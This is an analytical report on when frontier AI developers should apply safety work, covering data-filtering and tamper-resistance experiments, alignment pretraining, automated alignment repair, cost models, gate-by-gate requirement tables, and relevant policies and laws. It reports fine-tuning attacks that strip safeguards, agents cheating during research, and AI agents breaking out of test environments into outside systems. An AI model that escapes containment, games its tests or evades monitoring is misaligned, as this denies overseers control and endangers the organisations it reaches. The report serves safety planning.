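In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters (weights) from scratch on 550 billion tokens each. They trained some on ordinary data and others on data filtered to remove text related to biological threats. The stricter of two filters dropped the 8% to 9% of documents that contained at least two terms from a blocklist. In the last phase of training, the milder filter sent such documents to a small classifier, which kept some of them.

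The researchers tested the models with harmless biology questions that stand in for dangerous ones. Always choosing the longest answer scored 46% on the original test, so they removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone. When the models could not compare the options, the unfiltered model scored 36% and the strictly filtered one scored 24%, about the same as guessing. Filtering barely changed the average score on general tests, which went from 56.1% to 55.5%.

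For comparison, O'Brien and colleagues applied circuit breaking to unfiltered models. This post-training method scrambles a model's internal signals when it processes harmful text. Before any tampering, circuit breaking worked about as well as filtering. The team then fine-tuned (further trained) the models on 305 million tokens of relevant scientific text over 10,000 steps. The filtered models resisted this attack, and the team reports that filtering's advantage over earlier post-training safeguards was more than tenfold.

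Fine-tuning the models on Wikipedia articles unrelated to biological threats also quickly undid circuit breaking. It did not add to the filtered models' knowledge of those threats. A developer's own later training could therefore remove a late safeguard, even if nobody steals the weights.

The attack on the filtered models took 17 hours on two chips. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that this is little computing, since anyone equipped to run 100 steps can probably run thousands. They expect good training data to be harder for an attacker to get than computing power. The data and tests they used had cost their creators more than $200,000, and material for a real weapon might be harder to assemble, but nobody knows how much an attacker would need.

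Filtering did not stop the models from using the answer when the researchers put a passage containing it in the prompt. Circuit breaking did, but no combination of defences withstood both fine-tuning and a helpful passage. The study is also limited because the models were not trained to hold conversations and the questions tested factual knowledge, which is only part of what somebody would need to make a weapon.

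### How the comparison changes with model size

Rathi and Radford trained models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. Models this small can't show dangerous abilities, so they tried instead to remove medical knowledge while keeping knowledge of biology. They compared dropping whole documents with dropping only the medical tokens within them.

They expressed the strength of each filter as a slowdown. If a filtered model trained with computing power C_f has a certain loss on medical text, and an unfiltered model needs only C_u to reach the same loss, then

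slowdown = C_f ÷ C_u

At 1.8 billion parameters, the slowdown was about 30-fold for document filtering and more than 7,000-fold for token removal. The model with the medical tokens removed predicted medical text no better than an unfiltered model trained with less than a seven-thousandth of the computing power. Both filters had a larger effect on larger models.

To measure how much training an attacker would need to undo each safeguard, the researchers fine-tuned each model on medical papers until its loss matched that of an unfiltered model. At the largest size, undoing token removal took 13 times as many tokens as undoing unlearning, and undoing document filtering took 1.5 times as many. Document filtering's advantage over unlearning was much smaller than the one O'Brien and colleagues found over circuit breaking. As models grew, undoing each safeguard took a smaller share of the compute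 used in pretraining, and unlearning weakened fastest.

Rathi and Radford also provide the clearest evidence that delay can weaken a safeguard. In models of up to 521 million parameters, starting the filter 40% of the way through pretraining made it about ten times less effective, by which point the models had already learned from a large amount of medical text. The researchers measured how much the filter slowed the learning of medical knowledge, but did not test these models against attacks.

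### Suppressing knowledge during pretraining

In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) added a second measure to filtering. They removed the most medical documents, which made up 20% of the tokens, and used the most medical quarter of the removed material as negative examples. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step that adjusted the weights to make the model worse at predicting these documents.

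The table shows how many million tokens of medical papers an attacker needed to bring each model's loss on such papers down to that of an unfiltered model.

| Parameters | Document filtering | Token filtering | Document filtering, then unlearning | Document filtering with suppression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.39 |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.47 |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 1.58 |
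| 1.03 billion | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 2.09 |

At the largest model size, suppression multiplied the attacker's cost by about 20 compared with document filtering alone, and unlearning multiplied it by about 1.5. Glarou and Jaggi applied unlearning to a model whose training documents they had already filtered, so the second figure measures what unlearning adds to filtering, not the effect of unlearning alone.

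Comparing suppression with unlearning gives evidence about the effect of timing. Both methods started from the same filtered data and used the same number of medical tokens, but suppression used them during pretraining and unlearning used them afterwards. Suppression was about 14 times harder to undo. The two methods also change the weights differently, so timing may not explain the whole difference.

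An attacker needed only 2.09 million tokens to undo the strongest safeguard, about 0.01% of the tokens used in pretraining. This would take roughly two minutes on one chip, an estimate scaled down from the 17-hour attack by O'Brien and colleagues. Suppression also lost its lead over token filtering on medical questions by the end of a longer attack. Each model came from a single pretraining run, and the largest model used different settings.

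Filtering failed after about 100,000 tokens in Glarou and Jaggi's study but resisted 305 million in *Deep Ignorance*. The two studies defined failure differently. Glarou and Jaggi counted tokens until the model predicted medical papers as well as an unfiltered model did, and a small model can probably get there partly by picking up the papers' style and vocabulary. *Deep Ignorance* tested whether the model could answer specialist questions, which requires particular facts. The studies also used different models, filters and subjects, so their token counts aren't directly comparable.

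### Evidence against "the earlier the better"

Glarou and Jaggi also varied when suppression began, but kept the number of suppression steps fixed. This table gives the attacker's cost as a multiple of the cost after document filtering alone. A dash means they did not report a result for that starting point.

| Parameters | Start at 0% of pretraining | Start at 20% | Start at 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
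| 113 million | 3.05 | 3.01 | 3.67 |
| 224 million | 4.07 | 6.11 | 6.78 |
| 521 million | 13.53 | – | 16.01 |

The latest start gave the most tamper resistance at every model size where the researchers compared start times, but it did more damage to knowledge of biology, which they wanted to keep. At 521 million parameters, starting immediately preserved about 85% of that resistance and did less of this damage. They did not compare start times at 1.03 billion parameters.

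These results are consistent with the finding that late filtering works badly. Filtering cannot affect data the model has already trained on, while suppression acts on what the model has learned. All the models in this comparison were also trained on filtered data from the beginning. Glarou and Jaggi suggest that early in training a model has not yet separated medicine from related subjects, so trying to damage one also damages the others.

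Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, studied behaviour instead. They trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on 600 billion tokens. Their safety data included harmful texts rewritten to explain the danger, and conversations in which an assistant refuses a request. In some versions they also inserted a warning tag into harmful texts. They introduced this material at the start, or after 20% or 60% of pretraining, and used only safe data until then. They trained a fourth model, labelled 100%, only on safe data.

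The best time to start safety work depended on how the researchers used the model afterwards. In ordinary use, the model picks each next token from the ten most likely. With SafeBeam, it drafts several continuations at once, and the software discards those most likely to be followed by the warning tag.

| Test | Best start in ordinary use | Best start with SafeBeam |
|---|---|---|
| Straight after pretraining | 20% or 60% | 0% |
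| After post-training | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After further training on mathematics | About 20% | 0% |
| Under an automated attack on the prompt | No clear difference | 20% or 60% |

SafeBeam depends on a reliable link between the tag and harmful text, and a model that sees the tag from the beginning has longer to learn that link. For ordinary use, Sam and colleagues suggest that a model may learn safety more deeply once it has a general grasp of language. They did not test either explanation. A model that starts safety training later also sees less safety data, so the design does not separate the effect of timing from that of quantity. They respond that more safety data did not consistently produce safer models, so quantity is unlikely to explain the whole pattern, though it could explain part of it.

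### Why behaviour differs from knowledge

In ordinary use straight after pretraining, the model that saw only safe data was the least safe of the four. O'Brien and colleagues found the opposite for biology, where removing documents worked well. They suspect that filtering works better for specialist knowledge than for tendencies such as rudeness or willingness to help with harmful requests. Specialist knowledge is precise and comes from a small share of documents, so a model that never sees them has little to draw on. Tendencies do not depend on particular facts, and a model may have to recognise harmful material to avoid it. When they tested another team's models, filtering the training data for harmful content did not consistently improve resistance to fine-tuning.

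Filtering data (R1.2) might interfere with refusals (R1.3), since a model that knows nothing about a subject might not recognise when to refuse. Rathi and Radford tested this by training their filtered models to refuse medical questions and answer others. After token removal, the model refused medical questions twice as often as an unfiltered model and rarely refused other questions. The model trained on filtered documents refused other questions almost as often as medical ones. A developer can therefore combine filtering with refusals, but a crude filter may make refusal training harder.

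For values, adding good examples seems to work better than removing bad ones. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained 6.9-billion-parameter models and asked them 4,174 questions about situations in which an AI could, for instance, deceive its developers or avoid being shut down. Each question offered one acceptable action and one harmful one. On the main set, a model trained on ordinary web text chose the harmful action 45% of the time, and one trained without most discussion of AI chose it 31% of the time. A third model was trained with extra documents, about 1% of its data, in which AI systems faced such choices and behaved well. It chose the harmful action 9% of the time.

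The difference persisted after both models received the same post-training. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained without the extra documents chose the harmful action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model that had seen them. Tice and colleagues conclude that developers should work on values during pretraining as well as afterwards.

The researchers' own test of timing weakens the case for starting at the beginning. They took a model that had finished ordinary pretraining and trained it on one billion more tokens, half of them from documents about well-behaved AI. After post-training, it chose the harmful action 15.2% of the time, compared with 13.2% for a model that had seen such documents throughout. The model that saw them late was trained on about a tenth as many.

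The post-training in this study was also a weak comparison, because its safety examples mostly concerned toxic content and misuse, while the test questions concerned deception and power-seeking. A developer who aimed post-training at the tested behaviour might close much of the gap. Tice and colleagues also left out the reinforcement learning that frontier companies use, and answers to two-option questions are weak evidence of what an agent would do over a long task.

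### How well late repair can work

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) tested how far post-training alone could go. AI agents looked for ways to reduce ten failures, including deception, flattery and compliance with disguised harmful requests, in open models of roughly 2 to 7 billion parameters. For each failure, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours, reading earlier research, proposing training methods, trying each for about 30 minutes on one chip and sharing the results. The rules prohibited copying answers from a stronger model or training on the test questions, and disqualified any method that clearly reduced general ability.

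The best methods reduced all ten failures. The improvement extended to tests the agents had never seen and to models up to 4.7 times larger. On the seven failures for which experienced researchers had proposed ideas, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, although the researchers had no chance to revise theirs. The agents' scores are also somewhat inflated, because each is the best of about 150 noisy results. A monitor detected cheating in 2.4% of attempts, and Chen and colleagues excluded those attempts from the results.

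They also tried this on a much more capable model, an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet received most of Anthropic's usual alignment training. In about 60 hours, an agent based on Claude Sonnet 5 found a set of roughly 2,400 training examples that raised the model's score on a behavioural audit to 65%. The released model, with full alignment training, scored 72%. The early version had already received some alignment training, so the agent did not start from scratch.

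This is good evidence that a developer can repair a known, measurable behaviour late, but it does not show that the repair will last. Chen and colleagues did not test whether the improvements survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks or deliberate attempts to undo them. Late repair also depends on having a test for the failure, so it does little about problems nobody has thought to measure.

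### What the developer pays

None of these studies was designed to measure the developer's cost, but several contain figures that allow a partial estimate. O'Brien and colleagues calculate that their most compute-intensive filter used 0.83% as many arithmetic operations as the training run, and a lighter version used 0.61%. The share of chip time was probably larger, at roughly 14%. Their filtering occupied 80 chips for about a day and a half, or 2,880 chip-hours, while Tice and colleagues report about 20,000 chip-hours for a training run of the same size. The share of chip time may be larger because the filtering software left the chips idle for much of the time.

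The table applies the same calculation to the other methods. The last three figures are estimates based on the studies' numbers, and all the figures exclude staff time, data generation and most testing.

| Work on a small model | Approximate chip-hours |
|---|---|
| Filter the data before pretraining | 2,880 |
| Filter the data after pretraining and repeat the run | 22,900 |
| Train on one billion more tokens that include good examples | 36 |
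| Try 150 post-training methods for one failure | 75 |

If the only remedy for a missing filter is to repeat pretraining, filtering late takes about 8 times as many chip-hours as filtering early, and about 120 times as many arithmetic operations. The second ratio is similar to the hundredfold rise in Boehm's old curve for software. However, the table's late methods for changing behaviour use less than 1% of the compute of a new training run. Chen and colleagues put the fee for running each agent at about $4 an hour, so a full 48-hour search by five agents would cost under $1,000, not including the chips.

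Only filtering before a full training run keeps the knowledge out of the model, so the methods that need less computing are not equivalent to it. A late safeguard may also need repeating. If finding one takes 75 chip-hours and the developer has to search again after each of ten later rounds of training, the total rises to 825 chip-hours. That is still far less than a new run requires, so computing alone is a weak argument for doing all safety work early. Staff time and delay may matter more, but these experiments provide almost no evidence about either.

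### From small models to a frontier model behind an interface

When outsiders can reach a model only through an interface, the resources an attacker needs to remove a safeguard matter mainly if someone steals the weights. In normal use, the strength of the safeguard matters more, as do external filters, which these studies left out.

Tampering experiments are still useful for such a model. O'Brien and colleagues cite earlier research arguing that a model that resists many kinds of tampering probably lacks the ability altogether, and it is less likely that the model still has it in a hidden form. A developer could use resistance to tampering as evidence in a safety case, but that evidence would not cover what the model can look up with a search tool.

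Medical knowledge is an imperfect substitute for weapons knowledge in these experiments. Rathi and Radford's classifier found medical tokens in about 77% of documents. Dangerous biology is much rarer, which should make it easier to remove without damaging the model. An attacker who wants to restore medical knowledge can also download millions of papers, whereas suitable data on weapons would be harder to collect. For both reasons, filtering may work better on weapons knowledge than it did in the medical experiments. But those experiments mostly measure average performance over a large subject. R1 concerns a short list of key steps, and a model that does poorly on the subject overall might still be able to supply one of them.

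Model size is the larger uncertainty. The models the researchers trained from scratch had at most 6.9 billion parameters and were far less capable than current frontier models. In Rathi and Radford's experiments, filtering became more effective as models grew, but they warn that the trend could reverse if very capable models can learn from the few dangerous documents a filter misses. Their classifiers also learned from labels produced by much more capable models, and a company training the world's most capable model has no better model to produce those labels. The failed filter for gpt-oss is another reason to be cautious about extrapolating the trend.

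The evidence for late repair includes one test of behaviour in a frontier model, the early version of Claude Opus 4.8. But no comparable test shows that a developer can remove dangerous knowledge from a finished frontier model in a way that lasts, and the small-model results all suggest that this would be difficult.

Early filtering also creates a problem if the developer later wants the model to have the missing knowledge, for example to serve vaccine researchers. Rathi and Radford suggest offering a filtered model to the public and a fully capable one to trusted users. They expect that a developer could create the second model by training the filtered one on the missing material, without starting again. O'Brien and colleagues suggest a cheaper option: everyone uses the filtered model, but only trusted users can connect it to a database of sensitive information.

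## Deciding which stage each requirement belongs to

The experiments on timing bear on only a few of the twelve refined requirements, R1.1 to R1.6 and R2.1 to R2.6. A developer still has to assign all twelve to stages, and can do so by asking five questions about each:

1. When does the harm it prevents first become possible?
2. At which stage can someone do the work?
3. When can testers first get evidence that the work succeeded?
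4. What other work depends on it?
5. What would it cost to be late?

A developer can't start work on a safety requirement until the means to meet it exist, and should finish before the harm it is meant to prevent becomes possible. Between these two limits, the developer chooses a stage based on evidence, dependencies and cost.

### Finding the window

Misuse by people with few resources usually becomes a serious concern only after wide release, according to *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a guide from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers. Safeguards against it can therefore be added late in development. The guide warns that a model can be dangerous before release if it acts on its own in unexpected ways, deceives its testers, or is valuable to sophisticated adversaries who steal its weights during training.

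R1 matters before a model's release because insiders may already have access to it. Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026) point out in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* that Anthropic had Mythos Preview available internally for at least six weeks before announcing it. Companies also keep "helpful-only" versions, which lack the usual safeguards, for testing. An employee with access to one could misuse it long before the public sees the model.

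Sometimes a harm becomes possible before the means to prevent it exist. Until post-training has taught an agent to stop at its limits (R2.5), developers have to rely on containment (R2.1) and monitoring (R2.6). OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes how the company relies more on isolation and monitoring during training, and how the model's own alignment becomes more important as its access widens.

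Evidence that a requirement has been met may arrive after the work is finished. The data team finishes R1.2 before there is a model to test, so the evidence at the gate before pretraining has to come from planted documents and trials on small models. Direct evidence is due at the next gate. Some developers test a copy of the model saved late in training and use automated measures to check that later changes stay within bounds, but the Forum says these techniques are not yet reliable.

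### Five ways to schedule the work

Ernst and colleagues describe five patterns for combining features with architectural work, or work on the structure that crosscutting requirements depend on. Each pattern has a counterpart in AI development.

| Pattern | In software | For a frontier model | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| No early work | Build features and restructure the program if necessary | Add safeguards once tests show a dangerous ability | The best safeguard may no longer be available |
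| Hardening period | Fix faults just before release | Test and patch in the weeks before launch | Managers shorten it when the project is late |
| Planning up front | Settle the architecture before writing code | Set levels, filter data and build containment before pretraining | The plan takes too long or rests on wrong guesses |
| Stop and rebuild | Halt features to repair the structure | Halt training or release to repair safeguards | It is expensive and may follow an incident |
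| Steady work ahead of need | Keep the infrastructure slightly ahead of the features | Build tests and monitors for the next model all the time | The safety team loses touch with the model's developers |

Programmers call the pattern with no early work "You Aren't Going to Need It". Its advocates mean that a team should improve the structure as it goes, but Ernst and colleagues say many have taken it to mean "never do design". In AI, the pattern suits an output filter that engineers can install quickly, but not data filtering, because the model has already learned the dangerous knowledge by the time tests reveal it.

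The hardening period is easy to cut short. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in 'reckless' AI push* relayed a Financial Times report from April 2025 that OpenAI was giving testers days, compared with six months for GPT-4. OpenAI replied that it was still prioritising safety, with the help of automated tools. A late check can still work if someone is willing to stop the launch. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reported that OpenAI halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 over its researchers' safety concerns.

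Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) argue in *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* that most risk management should happen before the final training run, because strong containment takes a long time to build and commercial pressure is lower before a release date approaches. Anthropic's decision to delay pretraining until January fits this approach. Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, reports that the company is moving more than 100 additional employees to safety projects and improving its pretraining data and reinforcement learning tasks. However, Ernst and colleagues note that a team planning in advance is unlikely to foresee every consequence before it has built anything. This is a bigger problem for models because developers discover some of their abilities after training.

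In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI had to stop and restructure its research systems, and it disconnected the computers that train frontier models from the internet. It now also looks for weaknesses before they cause another incident, by having teams of its strongest models continually try to escape the new containment.

### How common the patterns are

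Ernst and colleagues asked people at three large organisations which pattern best matched their latest project. Planning up front was the most common answer, followed by steady work in parallel with features. In a survey at a large government contractor, one-third of respondents planned up front and nearly as many worked in parallel. These figures don't measure which pattern works best.

*Measure It?*, by Ernst, Bellomo and colleagues, appears to report more results from the three-organisation survey, which 1,831 people began and 536 completed. The survey covered technical debt, the extra work that earlier shortcuts create later. About 66% of respondents said their teams never dealt with it or did so only when it blocked their work. Stopping to rebuild may therefore be common even though few teams would plan to do it. The respondents presumably had an interest in technical debt, so they may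 have had more trouble with it than most.

Teams often plan up front when development takes a long time, safety is critical or several regulators are involved, and all three can apply to a frontier model. Teams also combine patterns. A developer could plan data filtering and containment up front, keep a permanent team working on tests and monitors, and test the whole system during a short hardening period before each gate.

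### Why tests come first

Ernst and colleagues borrow a rule for ordering work from SQALE, a method for managing technical debt. The rule is that a team should start with testability, reliability and changeability, because it can't work on other qualities without them. They use "testability" to mean having data that show whether the system has the required property.

*Managing Technical Debt with the SQALE Method* (Letouzey, 2016) explains what goes wrong when the work is done in a different order. A team can lose time by fixing faults in badly structured code that programmers will later have to rewrite. This happens when the team starts, as it naturally wants to, with the faults that do the most damage and take the least time to fix. In one example, making a program easy to change looks like two or three days' work but takes about 12, because the program must first be testable and reliable.

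Safety work on a model can be lost in the same way. If a team trains a model to refuse requests for 60 dangerous steps and the specialists then add 32 more, the team has to extend the training and repeat its tests. R1.1, the list of steps, therefore comes before R1.2, R1.3 and R1.4. For R2, a written rule about what counts as "unauthorised" comes before the requirements on instructions, training tasks, the agent's behaviour and monitoring.

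For a new model, putting testability first means building the evaluations before pretraining. The team can write the questions and staged situations and try them on the previous model. If a test doesn't detect an ability that model is known to have, the test needs more work. The old model's scores also provide a baseline.

The developer should also reserve testers and time. *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?* (Belfield, 2025) suggests that companies state before training who will evaluate the model, with what resources and for how long. The Forum reports that automated comparisons take days. More detailed tests of a model near a danger threshold can take a couple of weeks, or longer if they find something worrying.

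Some tests cannot be ready in advance. The Forum notes that teams often discover flaws in an experiment only when they run it. Campos and colleagues also wait until there is a model to attack before starting open-ended red-teaming, in which testers look for dangers nobody has listed.

Letouzey makes an exception when time is short. A team that doesn't have time to repair a program's structure should fix the faults likely to do the most damage, usually those affecting reliability and security. Similarly, a developer that finds an open internet connection in a test environment should close it immediately, even if it has no proper test for R2.1.

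### Calculating whether to wait

An example with invented numbers shows when early work is worthwhile. Suppose that filtering the training data costs 1 unit now, and that the only later remedy is a new training run costing 100 units. If *p* is the chance that the filter will prove necessary, waiting costs 100*p* on average, so filtering now is cheaper when *p* is above 1%.

If a later remedy costs 2 units and works just as well, filtering now is cheaper only if *p* is above 50%. In general, for a cost *c* now and *L* later, early work pays if

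p > c ÷ L

The experiments suggest that dangerous knowledge is closer to the 100-unit case and measurable behaviour closer to the 2-unit case. The threshold also depends on how compute is measured. In the earlier estimate for a small model, filtering late took about 120 times as many arithmetic operations as filtering early, but only 8 times as many chip-hours. The threshold is therefore below 1% when counting operations and about 13% when counting chip-hours.

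Waiting may also allow harm before the remedy is ready. If *H* is the expected harm when the filter proves necessary, the total loss from being late rises from *L* to *L* + *H*. If *H* is 8 units, the threshold falls from 1% to 0.9% when the remedy is a new run, and from 50% to 10% when it is a minor repair. Harm during the delay therefore affects the decision most when *L* is small. *H* can also include any loss from the late remedy working less well.

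On the other hand, a developer that waits may learn what it needs to filter. Let *q* be the chance that an early filter removes the wrong material, so that the late remedy is necessary anyway. Early work then pays if

p > c ÷ ((1 − q) × (L + H))

The table gives the chance of needing the filter above which it pays to filter now.

| What the developer counts | Later remedy costs 100 | Later remedy costs 2 |
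|---|---|---|
| Cost of the work only | 1% | 50% |
| Also 8 units of harm during the delay | 0.9% | 10% |
| Also a 50% chance that the early filter is wrong, but no harm | 2% | 100% |
| Both | 1.9% | 20% |

At 100%, early work never pays.

Sometimes the developer can learn without giving up the cheap option. Suppose *p* is 5%, the late remedy costs 100 units and there is no harm during the delay. A trial on small models costs 0.2 units and reduces the chance of a wrong filter from 50% to 10%. The average costs are:

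- **Wait:** 0.05 × 100 = 5 units.
- **Filter immediately:** 1 + 0.05 × 0.5 × 100 = 3.5 units.
- **Run the trial, then filter:** 0.2 + 1 + 0.05 × 0.1 × 100 = 1.7 units.

The calculation must also include side effects. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Mitigations* (2025) warns that removing all the biology that could help an attacker would make a model much less useful to scientists. If that loss were equivalent to 4 units, the total burden of filtering would be 5 units. Assuming the late remedy had no such side effect, filtering would then be worthwhile only if *p* were above 5% in the 100-unit case, and never in the 2-unit case.

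For R1, the harm could include many deaths, and nobody has a reliable estimate of its probability, so a developer could justify almost any decision by choosing a convenient value for *H*. It is safer to treat the end of the window as fixed and use the calculation only to choose a stage before that point.

### An allocation for R1 and R2

The two tables below apply the procedure to a model that the developer offers only through its own service. The levels are invented. Each level continues to apply after its gate unless a later row raises it.

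**R1: no meaningful help towards biological weapons**

| Gate | Required level | Evidence due |
|---|---|---|
| Before pretraining | R1.1: an estimated 10% of key steps missing at most. R1.2: the filter misses at most 1% of planted documents. R1.5: no outsider and no single employee can copy the weights | Two independent lists of steps; a count of planted documents that got through; a staged theft |
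| Before post-training | R1.2: the model does no better than guessing on the listed steps | Tests of the pretrained model, repeated after brief further training |
| Before internal deployment | R1.3: the model declines 95% of requests. R1.4: filters miss at most 10% of dangerous answers. R1.6: no minimum yet | Plain and disguised requests; filters run on answers the model should have refused; the number of training steps that removes the refusals; a list of people with access to helpful-only versions |
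| Before limited release | R1.3: 99%. R1.4: at most 5% missed. R1.6: a minimum based on the earlier measurement | Attacks by outside specialists on the whole system, including its search tool |
| Before general release | R1.3 and R1.4 together: fewer than 1 request in 1,000 gets a dangerous answer | About 3,000 varied attempts without a success, on the exact version for release |

**R2: no unauthorised actions by agents**

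| Gate | Required level | Evidence due |
|---|---|---|
| Before pretraining | A written rule on what agents may do without asking. R2.1: no way out of the company's own containment | Engineers apply the rule to sample cases and compare answers; the strongest existing model tries to escape |
| Before post-training | R2.1: no way out of any environment, including outside evaluators'. R2.3: correct instructions in all of them. R2.4: faults in fewer than 1% of training tasks. R2.6: the monitor blocks 90% of unauthorised actions | Inspection by another team; about 300 randomly chosen tasks without a fault; unannounced drills |
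| Before internal deployment | R2.2: no unnecessary permissions. R2.5: the agent stops and reports in 95% of staged conflicts. R2.6: 99% for agents that can change files | A review of permissions; staged conflicts; drills; records of misbehaviour during training |
| Before limited release | R2.5: 99%. R2.2 and R2.6: the same levels on partners' systems | Incident records from internal use; each partner's written agreement on permissions and monitoring |
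| Before general release | R2.2: minimal permissions by default. R2.5: 99% with unfamiliar tools too | All tests repeated on the version for release; incident records from partners |

Most of the work for R2 comes earlier than the work for R1. The main exception within R1 is security (R1.5), which has to be in place by the first day of pretraining because there are weights to steal from then on.

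Delaney and colleagues suggest evidence that would suit the gate before internal deployment. They ask whether a model has the means, motive and opportunity to misbehave. Capability tests address means, and reviews of permissions and monitoring address opportunity. Evidence about motive includes cases where the model cheated in training and results from "honeypots", staged situations that tempt it to misbehave.

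A developer that plans to publish the weights needs a different table for R1, because it could not rely on filters, refusals or security after publication. R1.2 would have to provide most of the protection, and it would have to require that the model still lack the missing knowledge after extensive further training. Before preparing the data, the developer should therefore decide whether to publish the weights.

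The tables are a starting point. Hawkins and colleagues expect engineers to revisit the training, the data or even the requirement after a failed test. If a safeguard cannot reach the necessary level, Campos and colleagues would halt development until it can.

### Common mistakes

Making every safety requirement due at general release would leave earlier tests uncovered, and several of 2026's best-known incidents happened during such tests. KTVU's list includes Google's Gemini, which got into three companies' systems during a test of its hacking abilities, and Meta's Muse, which got into one. Anthropic found three such cases when it reviewed 141,000 test runs.

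Unsafe internal use can also affect later models. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) describes internal deployment as "upstream" of external deployment because it helps determine which systems the public gets. For instance, if a company's internal agents write training tasks that reward cheating, the next model may learn to cheat.

**A requirement can end up without an owner between stages.** This can happen to R2.1 when an outside company runs the tests, because the developer may assume that the evaluator has closed the internet connection while the evaluator assumes the developer wants it open. Meta blamed its incident on a "misconfiguration" during testing by an outside firm, Irregular. Campos and colleagues recommend a register that names one person responsible for each risk. That person should stay responsible for the requirement through every gate instead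 of handing it to the next team. The Forum adds that whoever decides whether a model may proceed should have clear authority and be separate from the people who test it.

**Developers may rely on a level that later training has invalidated.** Sam and colleagues cite studies in which even harmless further training weakened a model's safe behaviour, so a result for R1.3 may not hold after the next round of training. The developer can run a short set of tests after every round and the full set on the final version.

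A result can also become outdated even when the weights stay the same, because people find better ways to draw abilities out of a model after its release. The Forum suggests giving results an expiry date, so each table entry should record that date and which copy of the weights the team tested.

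## What company policies and laws require at each stage

No company policy or law in force in December 2026 specifies a level and a piece of evidence for every gate, as the allocation tables for R1 and R2 do. The laws mostly require developers to write their own safety rules, follow them and report on the results. Company policies are stricter in places, but the companies can change them. Both contain far more about general release than about data preparation, even though data preparation is the only stage at which a developer can easily filter the data.

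### Legal duties, promises and goals

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have a voluntary policy on severe risks. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reached version 3.4 on 8 July 2026. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has been in its second version since April 2025, and OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it would revise the framework. Google DeepMind published the third version of its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025.

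The European Union's AI Act has covered general-purpose models since August 2025. A voluntary Code of Practice explains how developers can meet the Act's safety duties, which are binding. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect in January 2026. New York's RAISE Act will take effect on 1 January 2027.

In the table, a "legal duty" carries penalties, a "promise" is part of a policy that the company can amend, and a "goal" is something the company can miss without breaking its policy. The EU entries follow the Code.

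| Stage | Legal duties | Company promises | Company goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data preparation and pretraining | EU: notify the Commission of very large models; run tests at points the developer has chosen; protect the weights. California: publish and follow a safety framework | OpenAI: halt development at its Critical level until it has specified adequate safeguards. Anthropic: delay development in two situations that depend on competitors | Anthropic: keep and analyse records of all critical development work |
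| Post-training | EU: continue the tests | The same as for pretraining | Anthropic: assess alignment systematically, using interpretability |
| Internal deployment | California: cover internal use in the framework; send the state summaries of risk assessments, normally every three months | Anthropic: publish an analysis within 30 days of finding that an internal model could pose significantly greater risks. Google: review a safety case before large-scale internal use of models at its advanced AI research levels | Anthropic: detect worrying behaviour by staff and by AI systems |
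| Limited release | California: publish a report on the model, unless outsiders receive it mainly to develop or test it | Anthropic: control access for trusted users whom it exempts from its classifiers | None specific to this stage |
| General release | EU: complete a full risk assessment and report to the AI Office. California: publish a report on the model by release day | OpenAI: adequate safeguards for models at its High level. Google: an approved safety case for models at its critical levels. Anthropic: protections against chemical and biological weapons at least as strong as today's | Anthropic: find more weaknesses in its filters than paid outsiders do |
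| After release | EU: report serious incidents within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm. California: within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Anthropic: publish a Risk Report every three to six months | Anthropic: grade its own progress in public |

### How far the laws reach into development

The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model passing that threshold, or of learning that it will. Companies plan in advance how much computation a large training run will use, so the notice can be due before pretraining starts.

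The Code then requires lighter tests at "trigger points" during development, which a developer can define by time, computing power, development stage, number of users or the tools a model has. This is the closest the law comes to a schedule of gates. A signatory may continue development, release or use only after judging the risks acceptable, but the developer sets both the trigger points and the criteria for acceptable risk. The Code mentions filtering the training data as one possible safeguard but does not require it.

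Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also order a developer to restrict or withdraw a model.

SB 53 applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and its heaviest duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These larger developers must publish a framework that explains how they assess catastrophic risks, reduce them and protect unreleased weights. The law sets no levels of its own, so a company could lawfully publish a framework that doesn't include data filtering, but a company that promises to filter and then doesn't is in violation. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* put Anthropic's market value at around $1.3 trillion, so for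 a company that size the publicity would probably matter more than the fine.

What a company puts in this framework therefore matters a great deal, and at least two companies have kept it separate from their main policy. In May 2026, OpenAI published a separate document that covers SB 53 and the EU Code, while the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation of the company's approach (OpenAI, 2026). According to OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, the Preparedness Framework also describes practices that go beyond current law. Anthropic did something similar, and the blogger thezvi complains in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the company prepared one submission for the law and another "for real".

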